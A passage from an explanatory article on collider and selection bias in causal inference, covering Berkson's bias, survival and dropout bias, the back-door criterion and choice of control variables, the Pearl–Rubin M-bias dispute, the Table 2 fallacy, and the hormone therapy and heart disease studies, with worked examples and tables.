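|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio among all 2,784 people | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Odds ratio among the 257 recently in hospital | 4.06 | 0.37 |
| In hospital, of those with both conditions | 5 of 17 (29%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| In hospital, of those with only the first | 15 of 207 (7%) | 21 of 136 (15%) |
| In hospital, of those with only the second | 18 of 184 (10%) | 27 of 127 (21%) |
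| In hospital, of those with neither | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) |

Hospital data would have made a negligible association look strong in the first case and reversed an association in the second. But the hospital odds ratios depend on only five people with both conditions in the first case and one in the second, and their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 1.3 to 12 and 0.05 to 2.8. The second interval includes the population figure of 1.89, so chance could explain that whole discrepancy. Sackett also presents the two pairs as examples from a larger set of analyses, and people tend to choose striking examples. Still, the interviews show that admission rates for people with two conditions can differ greatly from what the rates for each condition alone would suggest.

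Berkson saw no easy way to correct the hospital figures, since the data needed for a correction would be enough to answer the original question. But Walter (1980) showed in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies* that the bias may be negligible if the suspected risk factor does not itself lead to hospital admission.

The same bias can arise wherever illness determines who gets counted. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's recollections, describes a 1950s claim, based on autopsies, that hardened arteries and cancer were negatively correlated. The statistician and the physician Willem van der Linden showed that the two diseases' different death risks could produce this correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. Electronic records make this mistake easier. In an invented example in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, students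 find no association between gout and rheumatoid arthritis in 10,000 randomly chosen patient charts. Classmates who save time by using only patients from the rheumatology clinic conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis.

### Dropout, survival and regression

Epidemiologists used to have separate names for the biases that come from studying hospital patients, volunteers or workers healthy enough to keep their jobs, and from participants dropping out. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argued that these biases share one structure. In each, the analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables. One is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Textbooks had defined selection bias as a difference between the association among the people analysed and the association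 among everyone eligible. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) objects that whether this difference exists can depend on the measure of association used, and that the definition gives little help in preventing the bias. Looking for a common effect is more practical, because researchers can do it while planning a study.

A randomised trial can make an HIV drug seem to prevent AIDS when it does not. Some patients leave the trial because of the drug's side effects, and others leave because they are too ill to attend. Patients who stay despite side effects are less likely to have been very ill. Among those who remain, the treated patients are therefore healthier than the untreated ones. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because patients drop out after they are randomised.

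The same problem arises when people don't return questionnaires. Sackett cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers but only 67% of cigarette smokers replied within 30 days. That difference alone would not make smoking and heart disease correlate, but it could if a family history of heart disease also affected people's willingness to reply, because replying would then be a collider. Hernán and colleagues point out that volunteering cannot cause this bias in a trial that randomises people only after they have agreed to take part, because neither the treatment nor anything that determines it can have influenced their agreement.

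A badly chosen comparison group can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose researchers want to know whether oestrogen causes heart attacks, so they compare women who have had a heart attack with women who haven't. For convenience, they choose many of the second group from women with broken hips. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so these women are less likely than average to have taken it. The heart attack patients will therefore have taken more oestrogen, on average, than the comparison group, even if it has no effect on the heart. The collider is being in the study, which both a heart attack and a broken hip make more likely.

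Survival is a collider that no study of the living can avoid. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial in which surgery reduces deaths at first and then has no further effect, while an unmeasured gene improves survival throughout. Suppose that 1,000 patients have surgery and 1,000 do not, and that half of each group carry the gene. These invented figures complete the example:

| | Surgery | No surgery |
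|---|---|---|
| Carriers who survive year 1 | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Non-carriers who survive year 1 | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Share of survivors without the gene | 47% | 33% |
| Carriers who die in year 2 (10% of survivors) | 45 | 40 |
| Non-carriers who die in year 2 (40% of survivors) | 160 | 80 |
| Death rate in year 2 | 24% | 20% |

Surgery looks harmful in the second year because it kept alive many non-carriers who would otherwise have died in the first. Over both years, 355 surgery patients die, compared with 520 of the others, and that comparison is unbiased. Medical trials often report a hazard ratio, which compares death rates at each moment among the people still alive. It therefore conditions on survival at every moment after the first, so a change in the ratio over time may reflect the changing mix of survivors.

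Stratifying the data or adding a variable to a regression can have the same effect as leaving people out. For example, HIV patients may receive treatment at each of two visits. The first treatment raises their count of CD4 immune cells, hidden damage to the immune system lowers it, and doctors use the count to decide whether to give the second treatment. If researchers adjust for the count, they compare patients with equal counts. Among patients with a low count, those already on treatment probably have worse hidden damage, since the drug should have raised their count. The first treatment then looks harmful. But if researchers don't adjust for the count, the second treatment looks harmful, because doctors give it to sicker patients. The count is a confounder for the second treatment and a collider for the first, so an ordinary regression cannot estimate both effects correctly.

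When people drop out of a study, Hernán and colleagues recommend weighting each person who remains by 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would remain. If four similar women enter and three leave, the one who remains counts as four. Weighting removes the bias only if the researchers have measured everything that independently predicts both leaving and the outcome, which they can't confirm from the data.

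### Why the bias is sometimes positive, and sometimes absent

The sign of the induced correlation depends on how the two causes combine. In the simplest positive case, one cause raises the collider and the other lowers it. If Z = X − Y + noise, the partial correlation between X and Y given Z is +0.5. The correlation can also be positive when both causes make selection more likely, as in Berkson's diabetes example.

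For yes-or-no variables, there is an exact rule. Let p₁₁ be the probability of entering the data with both causes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities with only one of them, and p₀₀ the probability with neither. Then

odds ratio in the data = odds ratio in the population × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁).

With the admission rates for respiratory and bone disease, the factor is about 3.8, which is what turns 1.06 into 4.06. Here are four invented selection rules for two independent causes, A and B, that each affect 20% of people:

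| Chance of entering the data with neither, one or both causes | Share with A, among those without B | Share with A, among those with B | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 20% | negative |
| 10%, 55%, 77.5% | 58% | 26% | negative |
| 10%, 30%, 90% | 43% | 43% | none |
| 5%, 10%, 80% | 33% | 67% | positive |

The first row shows the lamp factory. In the second row, 10% of people enter hospital for unrelated reasons, and each disease independently puts half of the people who have it in hospital. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* attributes the bias Berkson described to a "probabilistic union" of this kind, in which different conditions bring people to hospital at different rates. If the routes into hospital are fully independent and there are no other complications, the two diseases are always negatively associated among patients.

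In the third row, each cause triples the chance of entering the data, whether or not the other is present, and the association disappears. According to Hernán and colleagues, two independent causes remain independent within a group if the probability of being in that group is a product of one term that depends only on the first cause and another that depends only on the second. This condition can hold for the people left out of the data without holding for the people in it. In the second row, for example, the chance of staying out of hospital is 0.9, multiplied by 0.5 for each disease, so the diseases are independent among people at home but associated among patients.

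When both causes affect selection, they are always correlated among the included, the excluded or both. In the third row, A is present in 16% of excluded people without B but only 3% of excluded people with B. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the correlation must be negative in at least one of the two groups if both causes raise the chance of selection, or both lower it, and each does so whether or not the other is present.

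Hernán and colleagues give an example in which survival might follow the product rule. Suppose that surgery removes a tumour, that a gene affects the risk of a heart attack, and that deaths from the tumour and from heart attacks are otherwise unrelated. The chance of surviving is then the chance of not dying of the tumour times the chance of not dying of a heart attack, so surgery and the gene remain independent among survivors. Survival in the earlier table did not follow this rule, because surgery doubled non-carriers' chance of surviving but raised carriers' chance by only an eighth.

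The rule in the last row comes closer to requiring both causes for a person to enter the data. Finding one cause in a selected person then makes the other more likely. All four rows have the same causal graph, A → selection ← B, so the graph shows that collider bias is possible but not whether it would be positive or negative.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, extend the result beyond yes-or-no variables. They write the logarithm of the probability of selection as

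log P(selected | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY.

The last term measures how far the joint effect of X and Y on selection departs from the product of their separate effects. The bias in the coefficient for X equals δ₃ in a logistic or Poisson regression, and δ₃ times the residual variance in a linear one. If δ₃ is zero, these coefficients are unbiased, however strongly X and Y each affect selection. But if X affects Y, selection can distort the risk ratio even when δ₃ is zero.

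Researchers who use weighting to correct this bias often estimate the probability of selection with a logistic regression that has no interaction terms. Such a model omits the interaction that determines the bias, and Gkatzionis and colleagues conclude that the resulting weights will not adequately correct it.

### How large the bias can be

Linear models like the ones above give a first idea. The spurious correlation weakens as the collider moves further from the exposure and the outcome:

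| What affects the collider | Spurious correlation after conditioning |
|---|---|
| the exposure and the outcome | −0.5 |
| the exposure and a cause of the outcome | −0.32 |
| a cause of the exposure and a cause of the outcome (M-bias) | −0.2 |

Ignoring a confounder in the equivalent fork gives 0.5, the same size as the value in the first row. Greenland (2003), in *Quantifying biases in causal models*, similarly found that in simple causal models, stratifying on a variable that both exposure and disease affect often produced a bias comparable to ordinary confounding, whereas other kinds of collider bias tended to be much smaller.

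Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, calculated upper limits for the middle case, in which the exposure and a hidden cause of the outcome, U, both affect the collider. They used a formula by Smith and VanderWeele that needs four risk ratios: the strength of U's association with the collider (RR_UC) and with the outcome (RR_UY), each among exposed and among unexposed people. The observed risk ratio can exceed the true one by at most a factor of

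[RR_UY × RR_UC / (RR_UY + RR_UC − 1)] for the exposed × [the same expression] for the unexposed.

Each bracket has the same form as Ding and VanderWeele's limit on confounding. Banack and colleagues calculated the limit for every combination of the four risk ratios, with each set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. With all four at 4, the limit is 5.2, and with all four at 3 it is 3.2. If U has risk ratios of 2 in one group and no associations in the other, the limit is only 1.3. If U is unrelated to either the collider or the outcome in a group, that group's bracket is 1, however strong the other association is. This happens in both groups in about a fifth of the combinations, which makes the limit exactly 1.

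These figures are upper bounds, and the actual bias can be far lower. If U is very rare, for instance, even strong associations produce little bias, because nearly the same share of exposed and unexposed people in the data will have it. Banack and colleagues cite calculations by Flanders and Ye in which M-bias is typically below 5%, but rises to between 10% and 25% when the variables interact or are very common.

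So when a graph contains a collider, it makes sense to estimate the bias before dismissing a finding. M-bias alone might easily produce an observed risk ratio of 1.1, but would be unlikely to produce one of 3. The bias can be larger when the exposure itself affects selection, and Banack and colleagues note that it can then make a harmful exposure look protective. Researchers have proposed this explanation for the apparent benefits of obesity among the chronically ill and of smoking among mothers of low-birth-weight babies, and *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* raises the same concern about many COVID-19 studies.

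## Which variables should be adjusted for, and can the data say?

Adjusting for a confounder removes bias and adjusting for a collider creates it, so a researcher with a long list of measured variables has to choose among them. Given a causal graph, the choice is mechanical. It follows from a rule that Pearl published in 1995 and that Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, restate for working researchers. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

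1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

When both conditions hold, the adjustment formula from the kidney stone example, with Z in place of stone size, gives the effect of setting X. The first condition keeps mediators and any collider that X affects out of Z, and the second deals with confounding.

### The criterion on one graph

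Suppose someone wants to know how much night shifts raise blood pressure. Debt leads people to take night shifts for the extra pay, and it also raises their blood pressure through worry. Night shifts cost people sleep, which raises blood pressure too. The employer offers health check-ups to night workers, and the clinic calls people with high blood pressure back for more of them. The arrows are:

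- Debt → Night shifts and Debt → Blood pressure
- Night shifts → Lost sleep → Blood pressure
- Night shifts → Check-ups and Blood pressure → Check-ups

The first step is to rule out the descendants of night shifts. These are lost sleep and check-ups, so only debt remains. The second step is to list the paths with an arrow into night shifts. The only one is Night shifts ← Debt → Blood pressure. Debt is the middle of a fork on that path, so adjusting for debt blocks it. Check-ups are a collider, so the path through them is already blocked as long as nobody conditions on them. We should therefore adjust only for debt.

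To see how other choices of adjustment variables would worsen the estimate, suppose every arrow has a coefficient of 1 and every noise term has a variance of 1. The true effect of night shifts is then 1, all of it through lost sleep.

| Adjusting for | Estimated effect of night shifts |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 |
| debt | 1.0 |
| debt and lost sleep | 0 |
| debt and check-ups | −0.33 |
| debt, lost sleep and check-ups | −0.5 |

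Adjusting for every available variable gives the worst estimate in the table, and a larger sample would only make a researcher more confident in the false conclusion that night shifts lower blood pressure.

### Good, bad and neutral controls

Economists call a variable that makes an estimate worse a "bad control". Cinelli and colleagues work through 18 small graphs to show which variables deserve the name. These are the main cases:

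| The variable Z is … | What adjusting for Z does |
|---|---|
| a common cause of X and Y | removes confounding |
| a link between a hidden common cause and X or Y | removes confounding |
| a common cause of X and a mediator | removes confounding |
| a cause of Y only | leaves bias alone, improves precision |
| a cause of X only | reduces precision, and amplifies any confounding that remains |
| a mediator, or an effect of one | removes some or all of the effect |
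| an effect of X and of a hidden cause of Y | creates collider bias |
| an effect of Y | distorts the effect, unless it is zero |
| an effect of X that leads nowhere else | leaves bias alone, reduces precision |

The entry for a cause of X alone surprises many people. Suppose doctors prescribe a useless drug partly because they like it and partly because the patient is very ill, and that nobody has measured how ill the patients are. Let Z be the doctor's enthusiasm and U the illness:

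X = Z + U + noise

Y = U + noise,

where all the independent terms have a variance of 1. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1/3, all of it confounding. Adding Z raises the slope to 1/2. Enthusiasm was a harmless source of variation in prescribing, and holding it fixed means that illness accounts for more of what remains. In general, for linear models, the bias grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between Z and X. Here r² is 1/3, so the factor is 1.5.

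A variable like Z, which affects X and has no other connection with Y, is an instrumental variable. Rather than adjust for Z, researchers can better use it to estimate the effect of X on Y, by dividing the covariance of Z and Y by the covariance of Z and X. In this example that gives 0/1 = 0, the correct effect.

Adjusting for an effect of Y can bias the estimated effect of X. If Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, adjusting for Z halves the estimate, from 1 to 0.5. Y is a collider, a common effect of X and Y's other causes, and Z is a descendant of Y, so adjusting for Z makes X correlate with those causes. If X has no effect on Y, this correlation doesn't arise and the estimate stays at zero. A researcher who has adjusted for Z can therefore still test whether X has any effect, but can't trust the estimate of its size.

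Cinelli and colleagues show that being fixed before the treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a variable to be a good control. Textbooks often use timing as a shortcut, calling such variables good controls and variables that the treatment could affect bad ones. But adjusting for the variable in the last row of the table is harmless even though it comes after treatment, and adjusting for the doctor's enthusiasm is harmful even though it comes before.

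### M-bias and the dispute over it

The best-known exception to the timing rule is the M-shaped graph of the earlier example about vitamins and doctor visits. Let A affect X and M, and let B affect M and Y:

X = A + noise

M = A + B + noise

Y = B + noise,

with every variance on the right equal to 1. X has no effect on Y, and a regression of Y on X alone correctly gives a slope of 0. If M is in the regression too, the slope for X is

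[cov(X, Y) × var(M) − cov(X, M) × cov(M, Y)] / [var(X) × var(M) − cov(X, M)²]

= (0 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (2 × 3 − 1) = −0.2.

This graph set off a sharp dispute among statisticians. In 2007 Donald Rubin, the statistician behind the leading alternative to causal graphs, published a paper on observational studies that relied on propensity scores. A propensity score is a person's probability of receiving the treatment, given the measured covariates. Comparing people with similar scores evens out those covariates between the groups. Ian Shrier wrote to the journal to ask whether this method could leave more bias than making no adjustment. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, thought Rubin had not answered the question. Pearl replied that the method could leave more bias, and gave the M-graph as an extreme example. He added that in large samples, propensity scores produce the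 same bias as splitting the data by the same covariates. Arvid Sjölander also sent a letter on Shrier and Pearl's side.

Rubin's view came from experiments. In *For objective causal inference*, he argued that researchers should design an observational study to approximate a randomised one, without looking at the outcomes. Randomisation tends to balance every pre-treatment variable, so deliberately leaving one unbalanced seems to make the study less like a randomised one. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009) quotes Rubin's answer to the letters, in which he called omitting observed covariates "nonscientific ad hockery" and contrary to Bayesian principles. Rubin also considered M-bias very rare.

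Pearl replied that Bayesians also have to ask whether conditioning on a variable brings them closer to the quantity they want to estimate. Statisticians had long warned against adjusting for mediators, even though mediators are observed data too. On whether M-graphs are rare, Pearl pointed to Rubin's own analysis for the litigation against American tobacco companies, which listed seat-belt use as its first covariate. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease. It reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which may affect lung disease. If those attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is the M in an M-graph.

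Most statisticians hesitated over that "if". In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, Gelman (2009), a former student of Rubin, doubted that any two variables in social science are exactly unrelated. He preferred to control for every available pre-treatment predictor and then deal with whatever problems remained. He also took Pearl's worry to be that two biases might cancel, so that fixing one would expose the other. But the raw comparison in a pure M-graph is unbiased, so there are no biases to cancel.

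Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, turned the quarrel into a question of size. For a linear M-graph with standardised variables and no effect of X on Y, they showed that adjusting for M produces a bias of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²),

where a, b, c and d are the correlations along the four arrows, in order from X to Y. The worked example has correlations of about 0.71, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.71, which gives −0.2 again. Those are strong relationships. If all four correlations are 0.3, the bias is −0.008, and if they are 0.2 it is −0.0016. A product of four fractions is usually tiny, whereas ordinary confounding is a product of two.

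They then relaxed two assumptions. If A and B are correlated, the raw comparison is biased as well, and adjusting for M often helps. When that correlation and those along the arrows are all 0.2, adjusting removes more than a quarter of the bias. Even in the worked example, where the arrows are strong, the two choices are equally biased when the correlation between A and B is about 0.25, and adjusting is better above that. They also let M affect both X and Y. With every coefficient at 0.2, the bias is then 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Adjusting gave the smaller bias over 71% to 75% of the coefficient values they examined.

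In the seat-belt example, this favours Rubin. Income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and someone's attitude to health surely affects whether they smoke. Ding and Miratrix also examined three M-graphs that other researchers had proposed as realistic, and found that extra arrows were plausible in all of them.

Pearl was right about the mathematics, and Rubin was wrong to claim that adjusting for a pre-treatment variable is always proper. But adjusting seems the better default when nobody knows the variable's role. The percentages do not measure how often this default will help, since they count combinations of coefficients, many of them set equal for convenience, and not actual studies. A researcher with good reason to think that a variable is a strong collider should not adjust for it. Pearl later reported agreement that researchers should screen variables before putting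 them into a propensity score. The remaining question was how to identify the harmful ones, which Pearl looked for in the graph and Rubin in a probability model of how people came to be treated.

### Why the correlations rarely settle it

We can't choose which variables to adjust for from the data alone, because a chain and a fork can produce the same correlations. Suppose M has a correlation of 0.6 with both X and Y, and X and Y have a correlation of 0.36. In the chain X → M → Y, raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by 0.36 standard deviations, while in the fork X ← M → Y, raising X has no effect on Y.

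Knowing that M came before X rules out the chain, but that may not be enough. Take the M-graph from before and give X a real effect of 1, so that Y = X + B + noise. Regressing Y on X gives the correct slope of 1, and adding M changes it to 0.8. Now take a different world, in which M is an ordinary confounder:

X = M/3 + noise

Y = 0.8X + 0.4M + noise.

With suitable noise variances, X, M and Y have the same variances and covariances in both worlds. If the variables are normally distributed, we could not distinguish the worlds with any amount of data on these three variables. But the effect of X on Y is 1 in the first world and 0.8 in the second, and the regression should include M only in the second.

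If researchers knew that X had no effect on Y, they could use the data to tell the two graphs apart, because X and Y would be uncorrelated in the M-graph but correlated in the confounder graph. But they run the regression because they don't know the effect of X.

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023), in *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, note that a researcher can still discard a graph if the data clearly violate the independences it implies, and that a graph with several measured variables usually implies some. But several graphs that imply different adjustments may pass this test.

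The same paper shows what happens when software chooses the controls. Double machine learning, a method popular in economics, searches a large set of covariates for those that predict the treatment or the outcome and then adjusts for all of them. Hünermund and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with 100 covariates, of which ten mattered, and a true effect of 1. When the ten were confounders, the method found them and the bias was zero to three decimal places. When the ten were colliders in M-graphs, it usually selected all ten because they strongly predicted the treatment, and the bias was 0.12. A single such collider produced a bias of 0.05. The simulation gave these colliders strong links to the treatment, so the result doesn't contradict Ding and Miratrix, but it shows that the biases from several colliders can add up.

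Older methods that add or drop covariates one at a time have the same limitation. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, explains that they can preserve a sufficient set only if the starting list contained one and every test gives the correct result. The usual confidence intervals are also invalid afterwards because they don't account for the use of the data to choose the model.

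Measuring variables at the right time often helps more than using a better algorithm. In a study of exercise and heart disease, body weight could be a confounder, because heavy people may find exercise harder, or a mediator, because exercise reduces weight. If researchers measured exercise and weight on the same day, they can't separate these roles. VanderWeele suggests using weight from an earlier round of the study, which is unlikely to be a result of the exercise measured later. Inoue and colleagues warn of a similar problem with "baseline" scores. In a study of schooling and later mental decline, a test of mental ability taken before schooling is a sensible control, but one taken in middle age is partly a result of schooling, so adjusting for it can create collider bias.

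### Choosing with a partly known graph

Few researchers can draw every causal arrow among dozens of covariates. Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, observes that applied studies handle confounding in very different ways, although the basic theory is simple. Some researchers adjust for everything that precedes the exposure, which can introduce M-bias. Others adjust only for common causes of exposure and outcome. That works if they have measured all of them, but otherwise it can leave out a variable that could substitute for an unmeasured one. In the earlier tutoring example, a researcher with no data on wealth could still block the path by adjusting for school quality, which affects exam results but not tutoring.

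VanderWeele's rule asks only two questions about each pre-exposure covariate: does it affect the exposure, and does it affect the outcome? The full procedure is:

1. Adjust for every covariate that affects the exposure, the outcome or both.
2. Leave out any variable known to be an instrumental variable.
3. Add any variable that is a proxy for an unmeasured common cause of exposure and outcome.

If any subset of the measured covariates is enough to control confounding, the set that the first step selects is guaranteed to be enough too, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. This set includes school quality. It excludes the collider in a pure M-graph because that collider affects neither exposure nor outcome.

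The other two steps are practical amendments that exclude instruments and include proxies for common causes. Instruments are excluded because of the amplification described above, though VanderWeele concedes that researchers can seldom be sure that a variable is one. Adjusting for a proxy usually reduces confounding, but not always. For example, if a single cautious temperament affects both smoking and lung disease, seat-belt use is a proxy for a common cause and should be adjusted for. If seat-belt use instead reflects one trait that affects only smoking and another that affects only lung disease, it is a collider and should be left out. The rule narrows the argument between Rubin and Pearl to which of these accounts is right, a question psychologists might be able to help answer.

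The guarantee also does not apply when the measured covariates are inadequate. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* praises the rule but warns that in most observational studies some confounding may remain after following it. Researchers then need a sensitivity analysis, such as an E-value or an alternative.

### The Table 2 fallacy

A set of controls that is right for one exposure may be wrong for every other variable in the same regression. The second table in a medical paper often lists a coefficient for each variable in the model. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all those coefficients as the same kind of effect.

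Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, HIV and stroke. Smoking affects HIV and stroke, and HIV affects stroke. Age and smoking confound the effect of HIV on stroke, so the regression includes them along with HIV. The coefficient for HIV is then its total effect. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, so the coefficient for smoking leaves out whatever smoking does through HIV. The coefficient for age leaves out whatever age does through smoking or HIV.

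Westreich and Greenland also consider a hidden variable, U, that affects both smoking and stroke. The table below uses a linear version of their graphs, with a stroke-risk score as the outcome and every coefficient and noise variance set to 1.

| Variable | Total effect on stroke risk | Coefficient without U | Coefficient with U present but unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
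| Age | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Age has the largest total effect but, with U present, the smallest coefficient. U directly confounds the effect of smoking. It also distorts the coefficient for age, because age and U both affect smoking, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. The coefficient for HIV is still unbiased, since adjusting for age and smoking blocks every back-door path from HIV to stroke. The researchers would therefore estimate the effect of HIV correctly, but readers who also took the coefficients for smoking and age as effects would be misled.

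One remedy is to report only the main exposure's coefficient and name the covariates in a footnote. Researchers who want the other effects can fit a separate model for each. Without U, the model for the total effect of smoking should include age but not HIV, and the model for the total effect of age should include neither smoking nor HIV. In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, published five years after the fallacy was named, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) still described it as common.

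### What randomisation fixes, and what it leaves

Randomly assigning X removes every arrow into it, so no back-door path can exist and the back-door criterion is met without controlling for anything. This is why Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, say that randomisation eliminates confounding in principle. Chance can still leave the groups uneven in a small trial, but the confidence interval allows for that.

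Randomisation does not prevent the bias that arose in the earlier HIV trial, where patients left after assignment. Researchers can sometimes correct this bias, but the obvious correction can make it worse, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 400 patients and nothing to another 400. In each group, half the patients have a severe form of the disease and will relapse whatever they take, and the others will not. Nobody can tell at the start which patients have the severe form. The severe form adds 50 percentage points to the chance of feeling unwell after two weeks, and the drug's side effects add another 50. Of the patients who feel unwell, 80% leave the trial. Everyone else stays.

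| Patients who relapse | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had left | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Those who stayed | 40 of 160 (25%) | 120 of 320 (38%) |
| Those who stayed and had felt unwell | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Those who stayed and had felt well | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Those who stayed, after weighting | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

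Among those who stayed, the drug seems to prevent relapses, with a relapse rate 13 points lower. The drug looks even better if a researcher notices that feeling unwell drove people out and adjusts for it, because both the drug and the severe form make people feel unwell. The relapse rate is then 33 points lower, both among those who felt unwell and among those who didn't. A reader's comment under Gelman's article describes a simulation with the same pattern.

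The weighting described earlier uses the same information differently. Only one in five unwell patients stayed, so each one who stayed counts five times, while patients who felt well count once. In the drug group this gives 40 × 5 = 200 relapses and 20 × 5 + 100 = 200 patients without one. The weighted sample has the same make-up as the original 800, and the drug's false benefit disappears. The method depends on some unwell patients having stayed, because otherwise there would be nobody to give the extra weight to.

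Adjustment can work when the variable behind the dropout has a simpler history. Suppose patients leave either because of a rash that only the drug causes or because of the severe form itself, which acts on the decision directly. The path is then

Drug → Rash → Leaving ← Severe form → Relapse.

Looking only at patients who stayed opens this path at "Leaving". Adjusting for the rash blocks the path again, because the rash is the middle of a chain. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model this adjustment recovers the drug's full average effect, even though the rash appears after treatment.

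## Where have these errors misled real research?

Critics can draw a plausible causal graph with a collider for almost any study of patients or volunteers, so such a graph doesn't show that collider bias produced the result. Better evidence comes from data on the people the study left out, or from a reanalysis that removes the selection and gets a different answer. By that standard, selection very probably distorted the early studies of hormone therapy and the comparisons of small babies, though researchers still dispute how much. For the obesity paradox and the apparent protection smoking gave against COVID-19, collider bias is only a possible explanation. In a recent study of AI evaluation, selection clearly changed the result, but the researchers found no evidence that a collider was responsible.

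### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and American doctors prescribed it widely in the 1990s. Observational studies suggested that it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women taking oestrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to these hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* reports that the share of American women aged 52 to 65 using hormones fell from 39% in 2001 to 8% in 2009.

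The obvious explanation was confounding:

Hormone use ← General health → Heart disease.

Ray, in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, thought in 2003 that this "healthy HRT user" effect probably accounted for much of the disagreement. But Ray also pointed out that many of the women in the observational studies had been taking hormones for some time before the studies began. That adds a second graph, with a collider:

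Starting hormones → Still healthy at recruitment ← Sound arteries → No later heart disease.

Suppose that 10,000 women start taking hormones and 10,000 do not, and that 100 in each group have fragile arteries. Only these women have heart attacks. Their risk is normally 10% a year, but hormones raise it to 40% in the first year and have no effect after that. With these invented figures, 40 hormone users and 10 non-users have heart attacks in the first year. That leaves 60 users and 90 non-users with fragile arteries who have not had a heart attack, and 6 of the users and 9 of the non-users have one in the second year. In a study that recruited only women who had not had a heart attack by the start of the second year, hormones would appear to cut the risk by a third. Over both years, hormones more than double the risk, raising the number of heart attacks from 19 to 46.

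Even without this depletion, a study that recruits existing users would mislead, because it misses any harm that occurs early in use. *Point*, one side of a published debate about such studies, attributes the contradiction mainly to this missed early harm. In the trials, heart attack risk rose in the first years of use and then fell, and most of the women in the observational studies had already passed the period of higher risk.

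The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones, so researchers could compare these women directly with those in the trial. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues found hazard ratios 39% to 48% lower among the women who chose for themselves than in the trial. When researchers separated the women by how long they had been taking hormones, the heart disease results from the two groups agreed.

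Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, ran a second test on the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested hormones were protective. They treated the data as a sequence of trials. In each, they compared eligible women who had just started the combined hormones with eligible women who had not, regardless of whether the women later stopped or started. They repeated the analysis with weights that adjusted for whether women kept to their initial choice.

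| Hazard ratio for heart disease (95% interval) | By initial choice | Adjusted for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Later than that | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The overall protection disappeared, and the first two years looked harmful, as in the trial. Hernán and colleagues concluded that length of follow-up and how long after menopause women started hormones could largely explain the remaining differences from the trial. The redesign could not remove unmeasured differences between women who start hormones and women who don't, so if those differences had caused most of the apparent protection, some of it should have survived. But women who keep taking a pill for years may be unusually healthy in ways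 that new users are not, so some of what disappeared may have been confounding after all. Every interval in the table also includes 1.

Researchers still disagree about whether hormones protect women who start them early. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* (2020) found that observational studies still showed fewer heart attacks among users, with a pooled estimate of 0.79. Hormones may have affected the women in the trials differently because those women were older and had more existing illness, or the observational studies may still be biased.

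Changes in a trial's results over time are also hard to interpret, because the mix of survivors changes, as described earlier. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports that in HERS, a trial in women who already had heart disease, the hazard ratio was 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in years four and five, and 0.99 overall. The drop to 0.67 does not necessarily mean that the therapy had a delayed benefit.

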